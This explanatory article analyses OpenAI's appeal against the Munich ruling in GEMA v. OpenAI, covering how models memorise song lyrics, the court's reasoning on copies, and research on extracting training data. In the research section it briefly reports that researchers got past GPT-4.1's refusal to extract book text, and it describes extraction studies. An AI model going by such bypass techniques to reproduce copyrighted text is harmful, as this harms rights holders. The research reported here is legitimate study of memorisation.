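# OpenAI's appeal against the GEMA song-lyrics ruling in Germany

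## The lawsuit, the ruling and the appeal in outline

GEMA v. OpenAI is a German copyright case about whether a language model that can repeat a song's lyrics contains a copy of them. GEMA, a collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine German songs. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics, in whole or in part, when GEMA's lawyers asked for them. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely for GEMA. It held that two of OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of the lyrics and that ChatGPT's answers also infringed the rights in them. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

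The reasons given by the Regional Court (usually abbreviated in German as "LG München I") run to more than 300 numbered paragraphs. They are published as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), or roughly "unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model".

### The parties and the songs

The court anonymised the defendants in the published text, but the law firm Hogan Lovells identifies them in its case overview, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, as OpenAI LLC and OpenAI Ireland Ltd. The American company ran ChatGPT for users in Germany from its launch on 30 November 2022. The Irish company took over the service for the European Economic Area on 14 December 2023, but the American company continued to offer the iPhone and iPad app.

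The lawsuit concerns the models 4 and 4o. OpenAI withdrew model 4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, months before the hearing, but this did not end the case. Under German law, a past infringement creates a presumption that it will happen again. Only a binding promise not to repeat it, backed by a penalty, removes that presumption, and OpenAI had not made one.

The nine songs come from nine writers, though not one each:

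- "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach
- "36 Grad" by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer
- "Bochum" and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer
- "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey
- "Junge" by Jan Vetter
- "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" by Rolf Zuckowski

The songs are a mix of pop and rock hits and children's songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, so GEMA did not have to prove this, which could have been difficult.

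GEMA also had to show that it was entitled to sue. It relied on contracts it had signed with the writers and music publishers at the end of 2024, specifically for this dispute. In them the writers gave GEMA the exclusive right to use their lyrics in AI models and systems, expressly including training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and output. They also assigned GEMA their claims to information and damages, and authorised it to go to court over their personal rights as authors.

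OpenAI challenged these contracts, arguing that GEMA's older, general agreements with the writers were opaque standard terms and therefore void, and that the new authorisations were so open-ended that the writers could not have understood their scope. The court disagreed because the writers had signed by hand and the parties had drawn up the contracts specifically for these infringements, so the writers could tell what they were authorising. The contracts also refer to "transferring" rights, although German law in principle lets authors grant rights of use but not transfer copyright itself. The court read the word as loose drafting for a grant, which is how German collecting societies have long used it.

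### From the first letter to the appeal

GEMA began preparing in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when its members' meeting changed the standard contract so that GEMA could declare a reservation of rights for its repertoire. Such a reservation, also known as an opt-out, excludes works from the general legal exception for text and data mining. GEMA published one on its website and wrote to OpenAI's parent company on 19 December 2023 to point it out.

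On 6 November 2024 GEMA's lawyers sent a formal warning letter, the customary demand to stop before a German copyright suit. GEMA filed its claim a week later, on 13 November 2024, according to the law firm CMS. The court heard the case on 29 September 2025, and GEMA reworded its claims shortly before and at the hearing, following pointers from the judges. The court ruled six weeks later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) the same day that the ruling was "for a limited set of lyrics" and did not affect the millions of people, businesses and developers using its technology in Germany.

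OpenAI appealed in late 2025, within weeks of the ruling. The appeal's docket number is 6 U 3662/25 e, and German courts put the year in which they register a case after the slash. The legal news service MLex also reported on 10 December 2025 that OpenAI was appealing (Hersey and Westphal, 2025, *OpenAI challenges AI copyright ruling in Germany that backed rightsholders*). Some accounts date the appeal to April 2026, which cannot be when OpenAI filed it. That date may belong to a later step in the same proceedings, but it is unclear which.

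Two days after that first report, Preiss and Hersey (2025) wrote in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* that they expected the appeal to depend on whether models memorise their training data. Following that argument requires a rough understanding of what happens inside a language model.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's predictions.

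Before training, software splits the training texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each distinct token a number. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of values that comes to reflect the token's meaning and its relations to other tokens. During training, the software repeatedly predicts how likely each possible next token is at some point in a text, compares this with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. Developers later train the model on selected prompts (what a user types in) paired with ideal outputs (what the chatbot returns). Human reviewers also compare outputs and rate them for qualities such as clarity, relevance and politeness.

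When a user enters a prompt, the software splits it into tokens and runs them through the same network. The result is a score z for every token that could come next. A formula known as the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 5, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. At 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 99.7%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Higher temperatures make the unlikely tokens more probable. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole sequence through the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

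An ordinary question has many plausible continuations, so two answers to the same prompt will differ. With song lyrics, however, if the same sequence of tokens appeared on many websites, training may have pushed the probability of each next token close to 100%.

Small differences in the probability of each token greatly affect whether a model reproduces a whole verse, because the probabilities multiply. In a hypothetical verse of 100 tokens, if the correct token has a probability of 90% at every step, the chance of getting the whole verse right is about 1 in 38,000. At 99% it is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A model may therefore return one passage word for word and make up the next. The output for "36 Grad" fit this pattern, with a verbatim chorus and a made-up verse.

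The court recorded as undisputed that ChatGPT's outputs at least sometimes match training texts in part, and that researchers have found no complete way to prevent this. The parties disagreed about what to call it, and much of the legal argument depends on the terms. GEMA distinguished memorisation, a state of the model in which the training text is fixed in the parameters and can be recovered, from regurgitation, an output that repeats all or part of a training text. OpenAI replied that researchers use "memorisation" only to mean a model's ability to generate text identical to its training data, so the term is another name for regurgitation and doesn't imply that the model stores the text.

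LG München I ruled in favour of GEMA. It defined memorisation as the complete incorporation of training data into the model's parameters, as opposed to merely extracting information from the data. OpenAI resists this definition because, once it is accepted, little more is needed to find that a copy was made.

### Copies, exceptions and courts

Reproduction is the legal term for making a copy, which in principle needs the right holder's permission. The German courts understand it as any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. "Indirectly" covers media that need a device, such as a record or an MP3 file. The German rule implements a 2001 EU directive that covers temporary and permanent copies of all or part of a work, "by any means and in any form". A separate right covers making a work available to the public, which means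 offering it so that people can access it where and when they choose.

The text and data mining exception, in section 44b of the German Copyright Act and Article 4 of a 2019 EU directive, limits the reproduction right. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information from them, especially about patterns, trends and correlations. Copyright does not protect the bare information in a text, so analysing the text for that information is not an infringement. But a computer usually has to copy the text first, and the exception permits that copying without payment unless the right holder has reserved their rights.

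GEMA's case started in the Regional Court. The Higher Regional Court now hears the appeal and can re-examine the law and, within limits, the facts. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, is the next level up and reviews only points of law.

The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg gives binding interpretations of EU law when a national court asks for one through a preliminary reference. The national court then decides the case itself, so the EU court is not a further level of appeal. GEMA had asked the Regional Court to make such a reference. The judges declined because they had no doubts about how to read the EU rules, although they acknowledged that the legal literature is divided on copies inside models.

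### What the court decided, and what it did not

The judges thought much of that disagreement comes from writers having different facts in mind. They therefore separated the life of a model into three phases, borrowing from an earlier Hamburg Regional Court ruling on a training dataset.

| Phase | What happens | Role in the lawsuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | Developers extract texts and convert them into a machine-readable form | Not in dispute | No ruling on OpenAI's conduct |
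| Training the model | Software analyses the texts and adjusts the parameters | GEMA objected to copies that remained in the model | GEMA won |
| Using the model | Users enter prompts and ChatGPT returns outputs | GEMA objected to the lyrics in the outputs | GEMA won |

The court held that the trained models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, that this was a reproduction, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover it. It also held that OpenAI, not the user who typed a simple question, was responsible for reproducing the lyrics in the outputs and making them available to the public. The court ordered OpenAI to stop using the lyrics in both the models and the outputs, disclose the extent of the use and the revenue from it, and pay damages.

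GEMA lost on one point, its request that the court forbid OpenAI from presenting altered lyrics as the work of the original writers. It based this request mainly on the general right of personality, which in German law protects a person's identity and reputation. For two of the songs, "36 Grad" and "Junge", the claim failed on the facts because ChatGPT had attributed them to the bands that perform them, 2raumwohnung and Die Ärzte, and had not named the writers.

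For the other seven, the court reasoned that this right protects people from having someone else's work attributed to them, but these outputs were altered versions of the writers' own lyrics. It also found that the harm affected only their professional lives and was not serious enough there to count. GEMA argued as a fallback that authors have a right to decide how a work carries their name. This failed because OpenAI may not use the altered lyrics anyway, so a separate ban on naming the writers would add nothing. GEMA's defeat was modest, and the court ordered it to pay 20% of the costs and OpenAI 80%.

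News reports and law-firm notes often described the ruling as much broader than it was. Klos (2025) wrote in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* that OpenAI must obtain a GEMA licence if it wants to train ChatGPT on German musicians' lyrics. The law firm Grünecker wrote in *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) that the court had held that training language models on copyrighted works infringes copyright.

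The court said that the text and data mining exception applies in principle to training AI models and can cover copies made to assemble a training dataset, so the ruling does not ban all training on protected works. It found an infringement because, in its view, the nine lyrics had ended up in the finished models. The European IP Helpdesk (2025) wrote that the exception does not allow the long-term incorporation of works into a model, which is close to what the court held.

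Still, the broad version has some basis in the ruling. In paragraph 209, LG München I wrote that if the state of the art offers no way to prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. The judges did not say that this condition holds, and they did not need the sentence to decide about nine songs. But OpenAI had told them that it could not completely prevent its models from generating training data. If the Higher Regional Court adopts the lower court's reasoning and accepts OpenAI's statement, the practical result could come close to what was reported in the headlines.

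## How the court decided that the models had memorised the lyrics

The court inferred what the parameters of models 4 and 4o contained from the answers ChatGPT gave when GEMA's lawyers asked about the nine songs. It did not examine the parameters themselves. The part of the ruling about copies inside the models depends on this inference, which OpenAI challenged on several grounds.

### GEMA's test

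The lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions in German, inserting the title of each song. They asked for the lyrics, the writer's name or the chorus, and in some cases then asked for the first or second verse. For each song, they gave the court a screenshot of the conversation and a side-by-side comparison of ChatGPT's answer with the original.

The lawyers used several accounts. Some answers came from the ordinary chatbot running on model 4, and others came from custom agents running on model 4o. A custom agent is a version of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with standing instructions. The lawyers gave these agents the role of a lyrics expert and added a note that the chatbot knows all the lyrics artists have written and can reproduce them correctly and in full. They also switched off web search for the agents, and LG München I recorded that ChatGPT did not search the web for any of the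 answers. A chatbot with web access could copy the lyrics from a website, and its answer would then not be evidence about the model.

None of the nine answers matched the original lyrics perfectly. The models reproduced so much of "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" that the court had no doubt they had memorised them. The answers for the other four songs mixed correct passages with invented lines.

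| Song | Passage that matched the original | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus | About 74 words |
| "Es schneit" | Chorus, apart from the punctuation | 34 words |
| "36 Grad" | Chorus | 25 words |
| "Männer" | First four lines of the first verse | 15 words |

In its version of "Es schneit", ChatGPT repeated the correct chorus three times among invented verses, spelling the chorus's last word differently each time. Whether such altered lyrics still infringe is a separate question about the outputs.

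GEMA's lawyers ran further rounds of questions, sometimes asking for a song's guitar chords and then, if ChatGPT returned only the chords, for the words as well. These rounds produced more outputs for all nine songs. The court cited these outputs in response to OpenAI's argument that a copy must allow the work to be played back repeatedly.

### From the outputs to the models

German civil judges weigh evidence freely and must be convinced that a fact is true. In this case, the court was convinced by comparing the original lyrics with the models' answers. Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained the models on the nine lyrics. GEMA had asked very simple questions, and the answers clearly reproduced the lyrics. The court thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, so it concluded that the models contained them.

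The judges cited Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) on whether the models could have produced the lyrics by chance. The essay argues that a model can only produce memorised text if that text is encoded in its parameters, because there is "nowhere else it could be."

The agreement about the training data was important because the court said that a simple comparison is enough when the training data are known, provided the prompts are simple and the text is long enough. Otherwise, researchers examine how certain the model is of its output, using measures such as perplexity (how well the model predicts a text) and entropy (how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible tokens). Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, wrote that the court accepted the comparison even without knowledge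 of the training data, but the judges did not go that far. A plaintiff who can't show that a work was in the training data will need more evidence than GEMA's screenshots.

GEMA also argued from prima facie evidence, which in German law lets a typical course of events stand in for full proof. It said that a system that is fed a text and later returns it has normally stored it. OpenAI replied that experience supports no such rule for language models. The court didn't rely on prima facie evidence, because the comparison had already convinced it.

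### OpenAI's objections and its riddle

OpenAI said that GEMA had provoked the outputs. According to OpenAI, the lawyers had tested their prompts several times and used the "expert" agents to steer the model away from neutral behaviour. It also argued that GEMA's own exhibits showed inconsistent results. Almost all the answers differed from the originals, so OpenAI classed them as hallucinations (false or invented output), not regurgitation.

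OpenAI submitted a riddle to show how far a user can steer ChatGPT. The chatbot had to solve 13 small tasks, each with a one-word answer, and join the answers into a sentence. One task was to multiply six by six, and another was to give the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. The finished sentence interleaved two lines from the chorus of "Atemlos" with words from the chorus of "36 Grad".

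The judges thought this example helped GEMA. To get two fragments, OpenAI had needed a long series of steering instructions that led away from the meaning of the lyrics, whereas GEMA had received recognisable songs after asking a few simple questions.

Research on memorisation explains why they were right. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot to repeat the first line of a Harry Potter novel, which it will do only because the line is in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test on 3,000 passages from a model's training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. The model repeated both sets equally often, so repeating a passage was no sign that it had memorised it. OpenAI's riddle also supplies the answer in the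 prompt, one word at a time, but GEMA's questions contained no lyrics apart from the titles.

The complaint about the agents deserves more attention than the court gave it. The court called GEMA's prompts simple and did not mention the standing instruction in its reasons. Such an instruction might make ChatGPT more likely to give an answer, or to make one up. But it contains no lyrics, so it can't be the source of the correct verse of "Über den Wolken" in the answer. It also affected only the agents on model 4o, but the published reasons don't show which model produced which answer, and the order covers both models.

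The published ruling does not give the number of repeated attempts. An illustrative calculation shows how much they could matter. Suppose a passage has 25 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98. The chance of getting the exact passage in one attempt is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. If each correct token has a probability of only 0.5, the chance falls to 0.5²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million.

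A lawyer who tries five times is almost certain to get the first passage at least once. Getting the second would take more than 30 million attempts on average. Repeated testing can therefore make a model look more reliable than it is, but a few more tries will not produce a long passage that the model has not learned. OpenAI's objection is relevant to how easily an ordinary user would get the lyrics, but it does much less to undermine the finding that the model had memorised them.

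### The dispute over randomness

The two sides also gave the court different accounts of why the answers varied.

GEMA argued that a trained model is a fixed mathematical function that always produces the same probabilities from the same input. It said chance enters only in decoding, when software picks a token, and that OpenAI chose to build in this randomness and could remove it by always picking the most probable token. GEMA concluded that the models contained the complete, unaltered lyrics and that decoding had caused the mistakes in the output. It added that memorised tokens often have probabilities close to 100%, so the lyrics come out consistently even with this randomness, and most of the variation is in the remarks before and after them.

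OpenAI denied that its technology uses a separate decoding algorithm after the model. It said that probabilities between words are not stored in the model and arise only when it processes a prompt, so the user's input always matters. According to OpenAI, the parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole training dataset, and the company keeps adjusting them after the main training, partly to prevent the model from repeating training texts. OpenAI also said it had not designed the models behind ChatGPT to always choose the most probable token, because doing so can trap a model in loops.

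These positions are largely compatible. OpenAI is right that a model stores no table of finished probabilities and has to calculate them for each prompt. But the parameters and the prompt determine the result, and the lack of a stored table doesn't explain why the calculation favours the exact words of one song. A pocket calculator stores no answers either, but it applies a general rule that works for any numbers. No general rule of German leads to the second line of "Über den Wolken", so the model must have learned it from the song.

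GEMA's claim that the models held the complete, unaltered lyrics is harder to accept. Randomness in the models' output could easily explain the changing spelling in "Es schneit". It might explain a whole invented verse, because one wrong word can change everything generated after it. But a model would also be likely to invent a verse if it had never memorised the real one.

The models' token probabilities would help to distinguish these cases. LG München I recorded that users of OpenAI's programming interface can request these probabilities before temperature and sampling are applied, but its reasoning cites none. The court left the technical dispute open because, under its concept of a copy, it was enough that the models could generate the lyrics in recognisable form.

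### What researchers have measured

The court relied partly on *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, for the general point that models can contain training data. They found more than 600 word-for-word samples of training data in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and OpenAI helped to confirm them. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted a considerable amount of training data from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind an earlier version of ChatGPT, and informed OpenAI before publishing. Later in the ruling, the judges cited both studies on the question of negligence, to show that OpenAI had long known about the problem.

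More recent work by Cooper distinguishes memorisation from output, which Cooper calls "extraction", much as GEMA does. A model can memorise a text that nobody manages to extract. OpenAI claims that researchers use "memorisation" only as another word for regurgitation. Cooper admits that people often use the terms loosely, so OpenAI's reading has some basis, but it is less careful than Cooper's.

The most detailed measurements come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models with downloadable parameters, using 200 books. At every tenth character of a book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching even 0.1% over 50 tokens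 requires an average probability of about 87% for each token.

The next table shows what share of two books lies within such passages, at two stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its Llama models.

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | Probability of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
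| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on Books3, a collection that contains both novels, so a work's presence in the training data does not reliably show whether a model memorised it. Averages are just as unreliable. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised perhaps 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

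In Munich, GEMA said that memorisation affects at least 1% of the training data, and OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug". Both claims could be true whether or not the models had memorised the nine songs in the case, so GEMA was right to test the songs themselves.

To test whether a capable model could simply guess such passages, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. In the novel for which they give detailed figures, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the threshold. For every other passage, the probability of an exact continuation stayed below 10⁻¹³%. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only famous quotations, such as passages from the King James Bible, which were probably elsewhere in its training data.

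Repetition of this kind is one of the main causes of memorisation, and model size is another. According to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), larger models memorise two to five times as much as smaller models of the same family. Lyrics are likely to be memorised because, as *Beyond English* (2025) points out, they rhyme and repeat themselves, and people post them on forums, social media and lyrics websites. That study gave GPT-4o and other models the titles and singers of songs and asked for the lyrics, which is nearly what GEMA did. It covered English, Chinese, French and Korean, but not German.

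Commercial chatbots are harder to study because outsiders can't inspect their parameters and developers train them to refuse some requests. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

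Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with these plain requests and returned 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers got past its safeguards, it returned 4.0% of the book and stopped at the end of the first chapter. Most runs with other books yielded 10% or less, and the settings differed too much between models to rank them. When a chatbot refuses to continue, as GPT-4.1 did, researchers cannot tell from its answers how much more of the book its parameters would have yielded.

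These studies are not independent of one another. A. Feder Cooper of Yale is an author of most of them, and also co-wrote both the 2023 study and the essay on which the court relied. But Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and another frequent co-author, has defended Meta, Stability AI and Anthropic in copyright cases, which does not suggest a bias towards rights holders. Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats it as well established that extracting a text from a model is evidence that the weights encode it in some form.

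### The nine songs by the researchers' standards

According to Cooper, the field requires a match of at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 37 English words, to claim memorisation. A shorter match may be a coincidence, or the prompt may have revealed the words. The passage from "Über den Wolken" is twice that minimum length. The five songs that ChatGPT returned in large part probably meet the minimum too, although the court gives no word counts for them.

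The other three songs are less clear. German words tend to break into more tokens than English ones, so the chorus of "Es schneit" may reach 50 tokens, and "36 Grad" could come close. The 15 words from "Männer" almost certainly fall short. All three passages also repeat the song's title, which GEMA's question had supplied. The title makes up four of the 15 words in "Männer", four of the 25 in "36 Grad" and eight of the 34 in "Es schneit".

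A model can sometimes predict text exactly without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had OLMo 2, a model with public training data, predict the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It got all ten right for 7.5% of the passages in its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. This problem almost disappears with 50 tokens from books. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, was enough to distinguish a training passage from unseen text.

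No one could extract a text with so low a probability by asking for it. The researchers therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for texts that a model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts. The answers to GEMA's plain questions suggest that several of the songs may meet this definition, but a proper test would need a success rate for each song and model.

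GEMA could also have asked the same agents the same questions about songs released after the models' training. The court mentions no such comparison in its reasons, but the lines ChatGPT invented partly make up for the lack of one. When the lawyers asked for the first verse of "36 Grad", ChatGPT made one up, and its general ability to write German pop lyrics did not lead it to the real words. These inventions make it more likely that the correct passages came from memory, since guessing evidently didn't work, although OpenAI cited them as evidence against regurgitation.

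Evidence in the appeal or in later cases could easily be more damaging to OpenAI than GEMA's. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study that included GPT-4o, reported that models given extra training on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. According to Cooper, current and prospective plaintiffs have been asking about citing the study.

Cooper considers the headline figures invalid. The study counted matches of as few as five words, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the target passages. In 24 of its 243 results, it reported coverage of 20% to 51% although no single output had matched more than 20 consecutive words of the target passage. But Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, some of which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction. GEMA's evidence of memorisation is much stronger than the short matches because its prompts revealed so little about the lyrics.

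The court's reasoning is weakest where it infers from parts of songs that the models had memorised whole songs. It defined memorisation as the complete incorporation of training data, and later wrote that the lyrics had passed completely into the parameters. For "Männer", the court describes four correct lines followed by invented text in its published reasons. GEMA's additional outputs may contain more of the song, but the court doesn't describe them.

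Partial memorisation is common. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection, but they could not extract some sections even when they gave the model the preceding 800 tokens of text. So the judges had no good reason to assume that the models had also memorised the verses missing from their output.

This may not help OpenAI much, since the order forbids copying the lyrics "in whole or in part". For most of the nine songs, there is strong evidence that the models had memorised substantial passages, and better measurements would probably confirm it. OpenAI has more room to argue about the legal consequences of memorisation. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues for treating the two separately, and Lemley and Cooper expect that, under existing copyright law, it will matter a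 great deal how much of a work is encoded and in what form.

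## Whether a text held in a model's parameters is a copy in law

Copyright law has no rule about memorisation, so to win its claim about the models themselves, GEMA needed the court to treat a model that has memorised a lyric as a reproduction of it, like a record or a photocopy. LG München I did so in paragraphs 176 to 190 of its ruling. Much of the criticism of the ruling concerns these paragraphs.

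### The legal test

The judges started from Article 2 of the 2001 EU directive, which covers copies made by any means and in any form. The EU Court of Justice reads these words broadly, partly because the directive's introductory recitals call for a broad definition and partly because its main aim is a high level of protection for right holders. Section 16 of the German Copyright Act likewise covers copies made by any process.

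LG München I gave examples of what courts have already accepted as copies: the digital version of a printed work, an MP3 file and a reduced version of a picture. A copy need not be permanent either, since the Court of Justice of the EU has held that the reproduction right can extend to transient fragments of a work in a satellite decoder's memory and on a television screen.

Neither EU nor German law has a fixed definition of a copy, so the judges used the Federal Court of Justice's formula, which requires physical fixation and perceptibility. They thought the EU court had implied the same requirements in its 2019 ruling on a sample from a Kraftwerk recording. They found them more clearly in Advocate General Maciej Szpunar's non-binding advisory opinion in that case.

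The requirement that a copy be "physical" is broad enough to include data on a phone's memory card, even though nobody can read a song off the card by looking at it.

### How the court applied it to the parameters

The judges found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, as adjusted by training. OpenAI keeps the files containing those parameters on servers in the European Economic Area, including at one site in Germany. The court considered it irrelevant that the parameters only yield probabilities. The directive is meant to keep up with new forms of exploitation, so the technique used to fix a work does not matter.

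MP3 was the court's main example. An MP3 encoder throws away the parts of a recording that people can't hear and stores the rest in a much smaller file. The result differs from the original but is still a copy.

The judges said that a language model counts as holding a copy of the lyrics if the statistical information it derived in training enables it to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce them. The court adapted this test from OpenAI's description of its models as merely able to generate statistically probable sequences of tokens. It omitted "merely" and added the condition that the sequences recognisably reproduce the lyrics.

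To answer the objection that training breaks up a lyric and spreads it over the parameters, the judges borrowed a comparison with progressive JPEG files from Pesch and Böhme's 2023 article in the law journal GRUR. Such a file stores a picture in several passes, starting with a rough version of the whole image and adding finer detail each time, so the data for one corner are scattered through the file. The court also cited Sesing-Wagenpfeil (2024), who calls a memorised text a path through the model that training has marked strongly enough to describe the protected wording.

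The court readily found the second element, perceptibility, because anyone with a screen and the chatbot could get the lyrics by asking a simple question. The judges added, again following Pesch and Böhme, that a model contains a copy even if making the work perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. They noted that Raue, in a leading commentary on the Copyright Act, disagrees.

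OpenAI had also pointed to the second paragraph of section 16, which mentions devices for the "repeatable" playback of images and sounds. According to the court, lawmakers added that paragraph in 1965 only to make clear that records, tapes and films count as copies, not to narrow the right, and Article 2 does not require repeatable playback.

### Why the court left the mechanism open

This allowed the judges to avoid deciding how memorisation works. In paragraph 186 they wrote that it is irrelevant whether one describes the model as storing the training data or, as OpenAI does, as having parameters that reflect the patterns of the whole dataset. They considered it decisive that the lyrics are in the model in reproducible form and "thus" embodied in it.

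The court's "thus" is a weak point because the test has two elements, fixation and perceptibility, and the court inferred both from the model's output of the lyrics. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as a copy, even without a physical copy in the model. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, questions whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as reproduction.

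Like the model, a singer who knows "Atemlos" by heart can reproduce it on request, but nobody calls the singer a copy of the song. Physical fixation must therefore require more than the ability to reproduce a work.

In this case, though, the court had more than a possibility to rely on, because OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics and accepted that training texts contribute to the values of the parameters. Unlike the singer's memory, the parameters are a lasting record in a file. If training on a lyric changed that file so that the model now outputs the lyric when given its title, further investigation of the mechanism seems unlikely to add anything to the finding of fixation.

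Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a two-part blog post, disputes the same inference, arguing that GEMA only showed what users can get ChatGPT to output and that the court had to assume the lyrics were stored in the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files are in the Computer* has a good answer to this. It compares the problem to black holes, which nobody can observe directly but which physicists confirm exist from their effects on things they can measure. Getting a long training text out of a model is a similar indirect measurement.

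### OpenAI's case: no identifiable data

OpenAI told the court that no identifiable set of data in the model embodies any of the lyrics, which is a better argument than the general claim that models "learn patterns". With every earlier technology, one could objectively identify the data that represented a work, even if they were in fragments, such as the groove on a record or the scattered sectors of a hard disk that hold a file. In a language model, OpenAI said, no parameter or group of parameters represents a particular text, because every parameter reflects the whole training dataset.

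OpenAI also said that the supposed fixation of the lyrics came with no means of playing them back. An MP3 file has a published format, and players turn it into the same song every time. OpenAI described each ChatGPT answer, by contrast, as a new synthesis that depends on the user's words and that even the operator does not know in advance.

Much of this is true of most outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that not all learning is memorisation. They give the example of generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. No such picture exists in the training data, so the generator must have combined things it had learned separately. If OpenAI's models had produced the nine lyrics this way, OpenAI would have a strong case.

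The court answered that the law does not require a separable set of data. It did not decide whether anyone could find such a set, because all the parameters are in the model.

The judges also had to deal with EU rulings that writers have used to support such a requirement, for which they cited Leistner and Antoine (2025). In *Levola Hengelo* (2018), a cheese maker claimed copyright in the taste of a spreadable cheese. The EU Court of Justice refused because authorities must be able to identify a protected object clearly and precisely, and taste depends on subjective and variable sensations and experiences. *Cofemel* (2019), about clothing designs, repeated this identification requirement.

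The Munich court was right that neither ruling helps OpenAI, because both are about what can be a work, not what counts as a copy of one. Competitors need to know what they may not imitate, and they can't work that out from a taste. But the nine lyrics are written down, so anyone can tell exactly what is protected.

The judges then made their reasoning less clear by adding, with a citation to *Cofemel*, that the fixation in the model is in any case an object identifiable with sufficient precision and objectivity. The model did not have to meet that standard if it applies only to works, and if it also applies to copies, the judges should have said what the identifiable object is. That object is probably the whole model file, and OpenAI can reply on appeal that a file which also "embodies" millions of other texts does not identify any of them.

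### What the prompt supplies and what the model supplies

OpenAI's point about prompts raises a question that mathematics can answer. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI by suggesting that the makers of toothpicks be sued. His argument was that if you measured a toothpick precisely enough and turned the length into binary code and then into English, the right "prompt" would let you find the day's lead article somewhere on it.

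Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that one can find any text this way, so finding one proves nothing about the toothpick. All the information is in the instructions for where to look. A language model is different because it will not produce most texts, whatever the prompt.

Information theory offers a way to measure the difference. If a model, given a certain prompt, assigns a text the probability p, then someone who has the model needs this many further bits of information to recover the exact text:

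missing information = −log₂ p

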